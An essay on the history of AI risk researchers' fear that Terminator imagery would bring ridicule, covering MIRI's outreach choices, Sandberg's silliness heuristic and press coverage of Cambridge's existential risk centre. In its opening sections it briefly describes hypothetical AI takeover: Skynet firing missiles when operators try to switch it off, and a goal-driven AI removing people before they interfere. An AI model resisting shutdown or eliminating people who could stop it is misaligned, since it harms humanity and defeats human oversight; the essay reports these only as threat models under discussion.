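# Fear of Terminator-style ridicule as a reason for AI risk researchers to avoid the press

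## What the researchers feared, and the argument for staying out of the press

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the 2000s and 2010s, some people who worked on it expected journalists to reduce their arguments to images of killer robots, and expected readers to laugh. Some saw this as a reason to avoid the press. The images they had in mind came mostly from the Hollywood film series that began with *The Terminator* in 1984.

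In 2022 the pseudonymous writer skluug summarised the concern on the Effective Altruism Forum as two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Neither claim depends on the AI hating people. In *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an online book, Luke Muehlhauser reasoned that a machine with almost any goal, whether proving a theorem or maximising oil production, could find another use for the atoms in human bodies. He added that such a machine would have a motive to remove people before they could interfere.

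The idea is older than the films. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Huw Price (2024) finds it in Alan Turing's talks and writing of the early 1950s and in the work of the statistician I. J. Good about fifteen years later. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), including Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

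Few people worked on the problem before 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was studying existential risks, including machine intelligence, as early as 2001, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and around 2003 shifted its focus to giving a very capable AI safe goals. Muehlhauser ran the organisation in the early 2010s, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In Cambridge, Price (a philosopher of science), the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn began planning a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Price remembers AI risk as a fringe topic in 2011, and thinks Tallinn was the first person he had met who took it seriously.

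In the Terminator films, the American military hands control of its nuclear defences to an AI called Skynet. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. Most of humanity dies. Skynet then sends robots to hunt the survivors. Some of these robots, the Terminators, have metal skeletons, and many models have a covering that lets them pass as human. In 2029, when the human resistance is about to win, Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. Most of the first film follows that Terminator, and its metal skeleton with red eyes became the standard image of AI gone wrong. After 2018, people also began to dispute how closely the Skynet part of the story resembles the researchers' actual concern.

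### The argument in five premises

The full argument for avoiding the press seldom appears in one place. Assembled from essays and forum posts, it runs like this:

1. Journalists who cover AI risk will reduce it to killer robots.
2. Killer robots invite ridicule.
3. Ridicule leads the people whose help is needed to dismiss the concern.
4. The damage lasts.
5. Silence costs less than bad coverage.

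So a researcher who wants the problem solved should stay out of the papers.

The closest thing to an explicit version of this argument comes from a critic, skluug, who guessed at the reasoning of people who disown the films. Perhaps without noticing it, they reason that the public finds the plot silly, that they don't want the public to find AI risk silly, and that they should therefore deny the likeness. The argument above concludes instead that researchers should stay silent. Someone who expects silly and harmful coverage can still give the interview and correct the reporter, so the case for avoiding the press also depends on the claims that the damage lasts and that researchers lose little by staying silent.

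Checking the premises against events requires defining three terms. *Reduction* is coverage that replaces the researchers' argument with killer-robot imagery in pictures, headlines or film references. *Ridicule* is coverage or comment that treats the concern, or the people who hold it, as a joke. *Dismissal*, the feared result, means that scientists, funders or officials decline to consider the argument because it looks silly. An episode can fit one definition without fitting the others. For example, an editor can put a picture of a metal skeleton above a faithful account of the argument, and a columnist can mock the concern without mentioning robots.

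**Reduction.** Reporters did refer to the Terminator films. In an NPR radio piece of January 2011, which Muehlhauser quotes, the reporter Martin Kaste asked what could be worse than people hiding in ruins while lasers shot at them. The programmer Keefe Roedersheimer answered, "All the people are dead." A listener in the LessWrong thread *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* was amused that the programme reported the Institute's hatred of Terminator quotations right after using one. Scott Alexander's *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* (2014) parodied this kind of coverage by introducing terrorism as a staple of action movies that some experts think could become fact. But Alexander first conceded that the media had done a much better job than he expected. Articles that set out the researchers' reasoning count against this premise, whatever picture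 accompanies them. The NPR exchange is a mixed case, because the film reference gave Roedersheimer an opening to explain how the real worry differed.

On a podcast in March 2021, in remarks that skluug reproduces, the journalist Kelsey Piper said the Terminator films had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture a lone time traveller and robots that come to hate humanity will call the idea ridiculous. Some commentators did mock the field. In *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter to the Cambridge centre, an English professor who studies superheroes congratulated the centre's founders on looking sillier than he did. But killer robots can also frighten readers, and reporters can use the imagery seriously, so it need not lead to ridicule.

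Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject is so disreputable that anyone who approaches it with an open mind damages their own reputation. Other researchers therefore avoid it, and those already working on it cannot restore its standing because nobody respectable will examine their evidence. His example is cold fusion, the claim by Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons in 1989 that nuclear reactions can release useful heat near room temperature. Most laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and scientists soon came to regard the field as pathological science. Price objects that the greater the loss from wrongly ignoring something, the more improbable it must be before ignoring it is responsible. He applies the same rule to catastrophic risks.

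The cold fusion case supports only part of the argument. Failed replications and hostile journal editors, not films, gave cold fusion its bad reputation, and a reader who thinks the reputation was deserved will see no trap. AI risk also had a poor reputation in Cambridge before the newspapers covered it. Tallinn gave a public lecture there in February 2012, and Price recalls that some of the organisers worried the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. That spring, Price told Rees that people thought some of the proposed centre's topics "a bit flakey". The robot headlines about the centre came later, so they cannot explain that reaction, though the films, by then nearly thirty years old, may have contributed to it. Scientists, funders or officials who saw the jokes and took up the subject anyway would be evidence against this premise, as would those who turned it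 down for other reasons.

Jonah S. (2010) explained the same step differently in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Jonah S. argued that a listener who finds a speaker's claims incredible thinks less of the speaker, then of the speaker's cause, and becomes less willing to think about existential risk than before. Others who never heard the claims stay away to avoid the association. The claims in question were Yudkowsky's statements about the importance of his own work, and had nothing to do with robots. Jonah S., then a graduate student in mathematics, drew on conversations with clever acquaintances and offered no measurements. In 2014 Jonah S. added a note that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that the concerns, though legitimate, mattered less than they had seemed.

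Jonah S. understood Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, to believe that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting. Commenters under the post disagreed about whose opinion mattered. One wanted a few very good allies more than many lukewarm ones, and expected to have little effect on Congress, which had "called prediction markets terror markets". Another listed government funding agencies, technology companies, investors, military decision-makers and bright young people choosing a career. Newspaper mockery hardly matters if researchers need only a few very good allies, but it might matter a great deal if they need support from this wider group. In that case, never reaching those people also matters a great deal.

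The argument for avoiding the press assumes that early ridicule does lasting damage. The primacy effect, psychologists' term for the tendency of the first information people receive on an issue to shape their later views, would make this more likely. *Some Tools For Optimizing Our Media Use*, another LessWrong post, cites the effect to support the opposite policy of reaching people with good ideas before they form bad ones. Cold fusion also offers evidence for both sides. It was in disgrace for about thirty years, until a Google-funded research programme published in *Nature* in 2019. The programme's scientific results were mainly negative, but Price reports that the field's standing changed immediately. Major laboratories could work on it openly, and public money followed. A bad reputation can therefore last for decades and still improve quickly with the backing of a reputable sponsor. The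 Cambridge founders planned to give AI risk that kind of backing by using the university's name as a "reputational counterweight", a strategy for people who expect to be visible. If AI risk recovered within a few years of being laughed at, the premise of lasting damage is false for the field it was meant to protect.

One of the 2010 commenters argued that, for raising money, a person who thinks you are mad is no worse than a person who has never heard of you. An organisation that depends on a few enthusiastic donors can gain from dividing opinion, since the scoffers would not have given anyway. Jonah S. held that scoffers are worse than strangers, because they also resist the next person who raises the subject. Most of the case for silence depends on which of them was right. It would be weakened by evidence that interviews brought in donors, students or officials who would not otherwise have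 come, or that journalists used Terminator imagery even when researchers stayed silent and so could not correct it.

### Sandberg's silliness heuristic

*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* (Sandberg 2012) gives the fullest account of the fear. Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford with Bostrom, wrote the essay after newspapers illustrated their stories about the Cambridge plans with red-eyed robot heads. He begins with an asteroid that might hit the Earth, about which experts disagree. Most people would happily pay astronomers to find out more, even if the risk looked low, but nobody would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. Sandberg thought many people dismissed machine intelligence the way they would dismiss the demons, before it occurred to them to check what the experts thought.

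Sandberg uses the term "silliness heuristic" for the quick judgement people make, from the surface of a message, about whether it deserves any thought at all. He distinguishes four ways for a message to fail.

A claim has *epistemic* silliness when it seems false because it sounds like nonsense, offends common sense, seems wildly improbable or lacks credible experts. He says people judge this by matching patterns and seldom estimate a probability, and that they mention the missing experts mainly to end the conversation. A claim has *practical* silliness when it would change nothing for the listener if true. It has *social* silliness when it is associated with low-status people or has the wrong branding, so that taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish. It has *political* silliness when discussing it might harm the listener's community, when few people there support it, or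 when it violates something they hold sacred.

A picture of a Terminator mainly contributes to the first and third of these, by making AI risk look like fiction and the people who study it look like film fans. It has little to do with people's sense that the risk is remote or that no government would act on it, so researchers would still face those objections even if they kept pictures of robots out of the newspapers.

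Silliness spreads by association, much as disgust does. If the film seems silly, so does a theory that reminds people of it, a centre that studies the theory and a foundation that funds the centre, whatever the theory's merits. Sandberg compares this reaction to the "yuck" response in ethics and grants that it filters out a lot of real nonsense. But he objects that people's sense of the absurd comes from past experience and is no guide to things that have never happened.

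Sandberg then describes why news stories keep using robot images, as a loop of four steps. Journalists want contrast, and staid old Cambridge contemplating a wild future threat makes a good story, silly or not. They illustrate it with images from a shared culture, so if the Terminator is the main image of automation gone wrong, they use it, even when the researchers have explained that the danger is very different. News outlets copy one another, and each copy distorts the story further. Finally, people, including journalists, form their impressions from this coverage, and those impressions shape the next story. This can happen without a hostile reporter, and a careful interviewee cannot stop it. The headlines Sandberg collected are good evidence for the first three steps. He offers no data for the last, that readers and reporters absorb the joke and think less of the subject, and relies on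 general psychology instead.

Sandberg considers four ways for researchers to avoid ridicule, each with a drawback. They can be boring, but "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would not interest the public, decision-makers or grant bodies any more than it would a tabloid. They can talk only to important people, but these people use the same heuristic and are often more sensitive than others to social and political silliness. They can play down everything radical, but then they would give up the surprising conclusions that make such research worth doing, and spend their days hushing colleagues who still mention them. Or they can build up slowly, showing good sense on ordinary questions and leading listeners from one acceptable proposition to the next. He thought this perhaps the best method, though it does not fit into a sound-bite and "may take a lifetime or more".

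Staying out of the press amounts to being boring and talking only to important people, and Sandberg expected both to fail. He accepted nearly all of the argument but disagreed about the downsides of silence. The slow method bypasses the ordinary news cycle, so his essay partly supports a researcher who declines a television interview, but not one who declines to persuade anybody.

### Fictional evidence

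People often confuse the fear of ridicule with a separate objection to the films. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), Yudkowsky coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. He developed it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he complains that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first response was a film title. He worries about how the film then affects the listener's reasoning, which can go just as wrong in someone who takes Skynet seriously as in someone who laughs.

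A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to justify such a specific scenario in bits, each of which doubles the odds on a hypothesis. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, might take 100 bits to single out, which makes it one possibility among 2^100. It would take about 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to roughly one to four, the point at which the scenario deserves separate consideration. Seven more bits would raise them to 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the right possibility to ask about, and a person who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will happen has picked a possibility without that evidence.

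The film also affects which questions people ask. It suggests armies and a long struggle, so people ask who will win rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way its builders start it off. Yudkowsky noticed that journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, but never told him it would be like *2001*. Either answer to their question takes a film as the starting point. He also notes that talk of films brings a "general atmosphere of entertainment", which is the only point where his complaint overlaps with Sandberg's.

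People can also remember the films as if they were historical precedents. They ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state, even though nobody who saw the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yudkowsky once caught himself making a similar mistake when he defended the abilities of a character in a Vinge novel by arguing that the man had lost most of his hardware.

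Muehlhauser connected this to experimental psychology. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many. Every superhuman AI that anyone could remember in the early 2010s was fictional, and in fiction the humans usually win, because an abrupt extinction makes a poor film. Muehlhauser also warned of anchoring, in which people start from an irrelevant figure or image and adjust too little. Readers told to forget the Terminator would start from it anyway. If that is right, a researcher who opens an interview by disowning the film has already done their case some harm. This is a reason to choose opening words carefully, and Yudkowsky's essay does not advise avoiding reporters.

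### Other reasons for avoiding publicity

People who avoided journalists also had reasons besides fear of ridicule. Vivid talk about how powerful AI could become might draw money and talent into building it sooner. Editors cut quotations and choose headlines, so even an admiring article could get the argument wrong. Small organisations also had few people to spare. When readers asked in 2010 why nobody from the Singularity Institute had answered criticism of its public relations, a commenter replied that the staff were all busy running a conference for the AI researchers whom the Institute most wanted to impress. Another commenter supposed that the problem was one for a small group of computer and cognitive scientists, in which case newspaper readers could do nothing about it. The organisers of the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) kept the media out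 so that researchers from industry and academia could speak candidly. Declining an interview or closing an event to the press is therefore weak evidence of a fear of ridicule, unless the people who did so gave that as their reason.

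## The Singularity Institute: from film tie-ins to fewer interviews, 2004 to 2014

The Singularity Institute, the best-known early group working on AI risk, at first sought publicity through film. In May 2004 it asked for volunteers to help with a website that would "tie in" with *I, Robot*, a Hollywood film due out on 16 July. A blogger reposted the notice under the planned site's name, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004). The film drew on Isaac Asimov's stories, in which every robot is built to follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov often wrote about how the laws fail. The Institute wanted to do the same and get readers to think technically about whether such rules could make an AI moral.

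Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, launched the site the day before the film opened. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) called the film's release "a wonderful chance to engage more people" with the perils and promise of AI. He said the constraints in the film looked dangerous and inadequate. The site would offer articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog about the film and the laws, a newsletter and a reading list. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, said technologists such as Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy had started to inform the public but that "much more awareness is now needed". Neither man expressed worry that a robot film would make the Institute look silly.

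On the day of the release, the blog Boing Boing (2004) and the technology news site Slashdot, in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, both printed Emerson's description of the site almost unchanged. Slashdot ran it above a reader's review of the film. Both items included the Institute's question of whether the Three Laws were a reasonable guide for future AI, and neither made fun of it. This is weak evidence of how journalists would treat the subject, because the words were Emerson's own. Still, the film tie-in brought a fairly technical question to a large audience without turning it into a story about killer robots.

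### "Preventing Skynet"

The Institute made Anissimov its media director in early 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That May, as the fourth Terminator film reached cinemas, he launched a website called "Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet". It was meant to host a series of essays on building AI that is safe for humans, and one of the first three was an old piece by Yudkowsky.

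The site prompted a debate on LessWrong about almost exactly the fear that Sandberg would describe three years later. The pseudonymous Roko (2009), in *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, thought the association with fiction "probably unhelpful" but the publicity around the film "probably worth it", and asked how such a site could change the opinions of millions of people. Roko had talked to many clever people about the problem, and nearly all of them found some reason to do nothing, even if they only said it was interesting and changed the subject. Roko put this down to conformity, giving the example of people who unplug their phone chargers because everyone around them approves, though it saves a trivial amount of power and few of them have looked at the numbers.

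A commenter on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, jimmy, came closest to arguing against publicity. If publicity linked the cause with "nut jobs", jimmy wrote, rational people might overlook the cause, and the publicity would do more harm than good. But jimmy also saw how it might help, and thought the answer depended on how much the Institute valued attention from people who were not rational about the subject. In the same comment, jimmy described raising AI risk with two people, who did not think the idea was silly but did nothing about it. A roommate agreed that it was a big deal and kept supporting cancer fundraisers. A friend was terrified and asked how jimmy could go on living normally, then decided to forget the conversation because one person was unlikely to make a difference.

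Another commenter, steven0461, blamed the films more directly, arguing that once a fictional version of a real possibility becomes famous, anyone who raises the real one looks like a "stupid fanperson mistaking the fictional trope for something real". A third, thomblake, supposed that most people ignore Skynet for the same reason they ignore zombies and dragons, and pointed out that most people had never seen a Terminator film.

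The longest reply came from derekz, who donated to the Institute and thought the films were beside the point. Everybody already knew that AI might kill them, derekz argued, just as they knew about meteors and engineered viruses, but policymakers paid attention to only some of these dangers. The Institute had to show that the danger from AI was likely and near, because "without that it's just a scary sci-fi movie". If the message was "don't build Skynet", derekz expected funding agencies to agree not to fund Skynet and AI researchers to reply that they weren't building it.

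steven0461 cited a paper that he found convincing, and derekz went through it. The paper argued that people wrongly expect an AI to share human kindness, that an AI able to improve itself might become far more capable than anyone expected, and that it could then wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals. derekz accepted all of this as possible. But derekz found only three arguments that it might happen soon: an analogy with the surprise of the first nuclear chain reaction, the observation that breakthroughs don't follow a timetable, and the possibility that the necessary computing power already existed. None of these shows that it probably will. derekz thought outsiders compared believers to a religious cult because believers went from "might" to "probably" without explaining how.

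Vladimir Nesov replied that the stakes were so high that even a modest probability justified action. Another commenter objected that the stakes were high on both sides, since holding back AI until someone could prove it safe might leave humanity less able to survive other threats. Nesov's point may justify a donation from someone who already reasons about expected value, but it gives a funding agency little help in choosing among dozens of remote dangers. And if derekz was right, researchers could avoid both films and reporters and still face ridicule, because their published case was weak.

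In the same thread, Richard Kennaway thought the Institute needed to convince only the people working on AI, a few thousand at most, who had surely all heard of the issue. Roko, who was in an AI department, answered that almost nobody there had heard of it, and that researchers depend on funders, funders on politicians, and politicians on voters.

### The AI profession's answer

Leading AI researchers had just met to discuss the subject. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Horvitz and Selman (*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, and its organisers modelled it on the 1975 meeting there on the safety of recombinant DNA. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited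 media coverage and "anxieties about AI" among the public and scientists, and asked the panel to separate myths from real possibilities.

The interim report of August 2009 recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took this as an attempt to soothe a public frightened by films. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) wanted a public debate that relied neither on "fantastic movie plots" nor on assurances that humans were in control. AAAI's wording partly supports his reading, since it mentions public anxiety, though not films. The panel was concerned that people might be too frightened of AI, and it proposed talking to them more. This concern was nearly the reverse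 of the one this argument attributes to AI risk researchers.

Newspapers covered the panel before its interim report appeared. In July The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with a robot that could find an electrical socket, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones. The caption under a photograph of the robot read "Servant now, master later?" A computer scientist who knew several of the panellists wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) that the front-page story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Yet one of those panellists, David McAllester, had told the same blogger that machines would definitely out-think humans eventually and might within a couple of decades. The panel's sceptical majority got much the same science-fiction treatment that the Institute's supporters worried about. Reassurance from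 established scientists did not prevent this coverage, and the Institute could not have prevented it by staying silent.

Horvitz also told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion". The reader who submitted the story to Slashdot, where it appeared as *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, singled this out as its best line. A leader of the profession had made a dismissive comparison that had nothing to do with killer robots.

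In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the panel felt the field needed careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panellists found them "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. AI researchers did dismiss the concern in 2009, as the argument for silence predicts. But Selman attributes the change to technical progress, not better publicity, and he doesn't blame films for the earlier attitude. Because opinion shifted within about five years, the episode is also poor evidence that early dismissal does permanent damage.

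### The dispute of 2010

The dispute over *Existential Risk and Public Relations* was about Yudkowsky's claims for his own work, not about films. In the main example, he had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety". He added that he knew of only one person who could take over the job of recognising another Yudkowsky. Jonah S. thought such remarks were so harmful that donating to the Institute might increase existential risk, and he urged donors to withhold their money until its staff spoke more carefully. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, had conceded some harm but thought the Institute's overall effect on the cause was positive.

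Yudkowsky, the commenter who hoped for a few very good allies, said he was concerned with the top 5 per cent of people, not the average case. He still cared how quickly ideas spread, since that determines how large a population the 5 per cent comes from. One reader asked how much of the Institute's money came from people Yudkowsky would consider mediocre. Another pointed out that in a democracy the other 95 per cent choose the government.

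Some readers defended plain speaking. One had watched Yudkowsky's video debates expecting him to back away from his stranger views when challenged. He answered directly instead, and the reader came to look forward to those moments. This reader would have stopped listening if Yudkowsky had presented a milder argument that he did not believe. Others thought Jonah S. had been too gentle. A newcomer said that harsh treatment had recently driven Roko away from LessWrong, and that an outsider would reasonably conclude "there's some loony cult thing going on here". Commenters then applied published checklists for identifying cults to LessWrong, but did not agree on the result.

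One commenter doubted that public relations was the main problem. The commenter argued that people who study epidemics present themselves better because they have to get through peer review and compete for government grants, and that an organisation worried about AI should likewise work closely with computer science departments. The year before, derekz had made the same complaint about the Institute's arguments, and this commenter extended it to the Institute's place in science.

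By October, Jonah S. thought the later posts in the series repeated the fault they criticised. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Jonah S. admitted to mistakes that had damaged the author's credibility and lost some of the readers the series most needed to persuade.

Supporters of the Institute did worry in 2010 that it looked ridiculous, because it seemed grandiose and cultish. Keeping Terminator references out of the newspapers would not have solved either problem, and the remedy these supporters proposed was more careful speech.

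### Jokes and donations

The Institute's staff kept talking to reporters who liked robot jokes. In 2011 the technology site Gizmodo, in *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously*, asked readers to donate to the Institute through a one-dollar donation site run by the article's author. The article called Gizmodo's readers "sci-fi nerds" and warned that those who gave nothing would be the first to carry dynamite through Skynet's front door. It also explained that the Institute's eight full-time staff, with less than $1 million a year, were looking for ways to make AI altruistic rather than indifferent or malevolent. Anissimov told Gizmodo that evolution had made humans selfish but that a designed system need not be.

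The Escapist, a video games magazine, picked up the story and called a dollar a small price "to keep Skynet at bay". It also reported the Institute's actual worry, that an AI might take over resources such as solar and nuclear energy while pursuing its goals. Both outlets joked and used killer-robot imagery, but they also told readers what the Institute thought and asked them to support it, which suggests that ridicule does not always lead to dismissal.

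Supporters did prefer coverage without the jokes, and some looked to better headlines and credentials to avoid comparisons with fiction. In May 2012 LessWrong readers discussed an article in the British edition of *Wired* that quoted Muehlhauser and Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher. A commenter under *Short article on AI in UK online Wired* called it probably the best press the Institute had received so far, and thought the headline, about outsourcing, might even help by heading off the "Terminator!" reflex. Under Muehlhauser's post *AI Risk and Opportunity*, another reader said that many people dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction" and suggested introducing Vernor Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist.

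### What changed in 2013

The Institute's main outreach effort was the Singularity Summit, a conference it had held every year since 2006. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, offered to buy the Summit, and it completed the purchase in December. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the previous twelve years as "largely focused on movement-building" and announced a major transition. Anissimov left in January 2013, the month the Institute became MIRI.

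In April MIRI (2013) set out its new strategy, which was to do much less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of safe AI. Muehlhauser explained that he was not sure more outreach would achieve much, and that groups at Oxford and Cambridge were now doing it with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". He cited the November 2012 press coverage of the Cambridge centre as a success that MIRI could not hope to equal, although the same coverage had prompted Sandberg to write about silliness.

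MIRI also had practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Few people could do useful research on AI strategy, and academics often rejected its assumptions. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the cut in outreach began with the mid-2012 decision to negotiate the sale of the Summit, and that MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had failed. During 2013 the staff still gave talks at universities and technology companies, wrote a short article for the news site *Quartz* and did a radio interview. They also held two events in the San Francisco Bay Area and invited several major journalists to each, but no major stories followed. Only the talks at a gathering of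 effective altruists, who try to do good on the basis of evidence, had led to donations that MIRI could trace.

Muehlhauser blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between listeners' beliefs and the speaker's conclusion. In the early years, he wrote, Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people interested in future technology, and their replies resembled free association. Yudkowsky then wrote about reasoning in general, partly through a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. By 2013, MIRI's new donors and researchers had most often discovered its work through that story. Muehlhauser was describing a failure to follow the argument rather than ridicule of it, though films may have supplied some of the free association. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people often answered him with a film title.

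He said MIRI would probably make an exception to the cuts and publish something about *Transcendence*, a 2014 film about a superhuman AI, because the film was "a unique opportunity to direct many eyeballs to our writings". MIRI had also seen *I, Robot* as a chance for publicity ten years earlier.

The leaders gave similar reasons in private. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes an October 2013 meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what MIRI was doing and why. Neither mentioned ridicule in answering. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could solve it. Muehlhauser said that nobody else would do the technical work, that this work attracted exceptionally able people and more interest from academics, and that other groups had taken over community-building.

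Fear of ridicule is therefore not among the reasons MIRI gave for its change of focus, and writers who say that mockery drove it from the press are inferring a motive. The inference has some basis. MIRI cared about its standing with academics, envied the universities' prestige and dropped "Singularity" from its name, and an organisation might not want to admit that people laughed at it. But MIRI was also inviting journalists to its events, praising the Cambridge coverage and planning another film tie-in. That behaviour fits MIRI's own explanation, that others could do the job better, more easily than it fits embarrassment.

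The cuts continued into 2014, when a colleague in Cambridge remarked that MIRI had pulled back from the media. In June, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Muehlhauser wrote that this outreach was succeeding. AI researchers had begun to say the problem looked important and to ask what they and their students could do about it, and MIRI wanted a technical agenda ready for them.

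## The "Terminator centre" headlines about Cambridge, 2012 to 2014

The Cambridge centre had the prestige that MIRI lacked, and its founders used that prestige to seek publicity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, called the November 2012 launch a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He was commenting on LessWrong, under betterthanwell's post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). The founders could offer reporters some big names, but the centre had no employees, had published nothing and was still looking for its first funding.

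On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced that the centre would study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Most of the announcement was about AI. It opened with I. J. Good's prediction of an ultra-intelligent machine and mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*. Price compared humanity's possible future to the situation of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them. He recalled Tallinn telling him that, when he was feeling pessimistic, an accident with AI seemed a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease.

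The university had narrowed the subject to AI before any journalist wrote about it. This emphasis reflected the interests of two of the three founders. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price and Tallinn were very concerned about AI, while Rees worried most about biology and had offered bets on a biological disaster killing about a million people. The announcement did not mention robots or the Terminator, though Price did bring up science fiction himself. He granted that some of the ideas seemed far-fetched, but argued that it would be an additional danger if that impression kept real risks outside "serious" research.

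The Associated Press covered the plans soberly. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, asked whether computers could take over the world or whether that was "just the stuff of science fiction". Her only film reference was to HAL, the computer in *2001*. She wrote almost entirely about AI and let Price explain that people tended to regard the risk as "a flakey concern", but that dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious it was.

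The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* turned this into a warning that it would be dangerous to dismiss concerns about "a potential robot uprising". The article had a picture of the Terminator at the top, described Skynet, and ended by promising a launch the following year, "survival of the human race permitting". Although this framing reduced the argument to killer robots, the article also reported Price's actual fear, which was of machines that were "not malicious" but had interests that did not include people. It added that the centre would also study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change.

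Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* was a similar mixture. Fox took the story from the British tabloid *The Sun* and illustrated it with two pictures from Orion Pictures, which released the first Terminator film. The article began by describing a centre for "Terminator studies" that would examine the threat from robots. The next paragraph listed AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology as threats. Fox then quoted Price on intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us" and Rees on the public's habit of fretting about train crashes while ignoring unlikely catastrophes.

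Other outlets copied these stories. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) cited the BBC and said the centre would, "believe it or not", study robots taking over the world. The Indian newspaper Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) was agency copy based on a *Daily Mail* report. The technology site The Register turned Tallinn's remark about his pessimistic moments into the headline "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", one of the headlines Sandberg collected in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. It left out that Tallinn was talking about himself and about how he sometimes felt, though the article reported both.

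### Sixteen stories

betterthanwell linked to sixteen stories from the first two days, and a commenter called Manfred went through them looking for the films. Eight had a picture from the Terminator series and eleven referred to it in the text. Some had a picture without a reference in the text, so at least twelve of the sixteen used the films in some way. Only the *New Scientist* story had neither a Terminator picture nor any mention in the text of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger, the actor who played the Terminator. That story was Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, and even Coghlan put robots that escape human control at the head of a list that went on to nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change.

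The poster, betterthanwell, called the sixteen stories "a small selection", gave no rule for choosing them, and noted that Google News had found 119 sources. betterthanwell was struck by the number of Terminator photographs and may have picked out the stories that had them. At least one link was an odd choice, since its address mentioned a Disney robot that catches grenades and another that flips burgers. The count therefore can't show what share of all the coverage used the films. It does show that the imagery that researchers expected appeared within two days at some of the largest news organisations in Britain and the United States.

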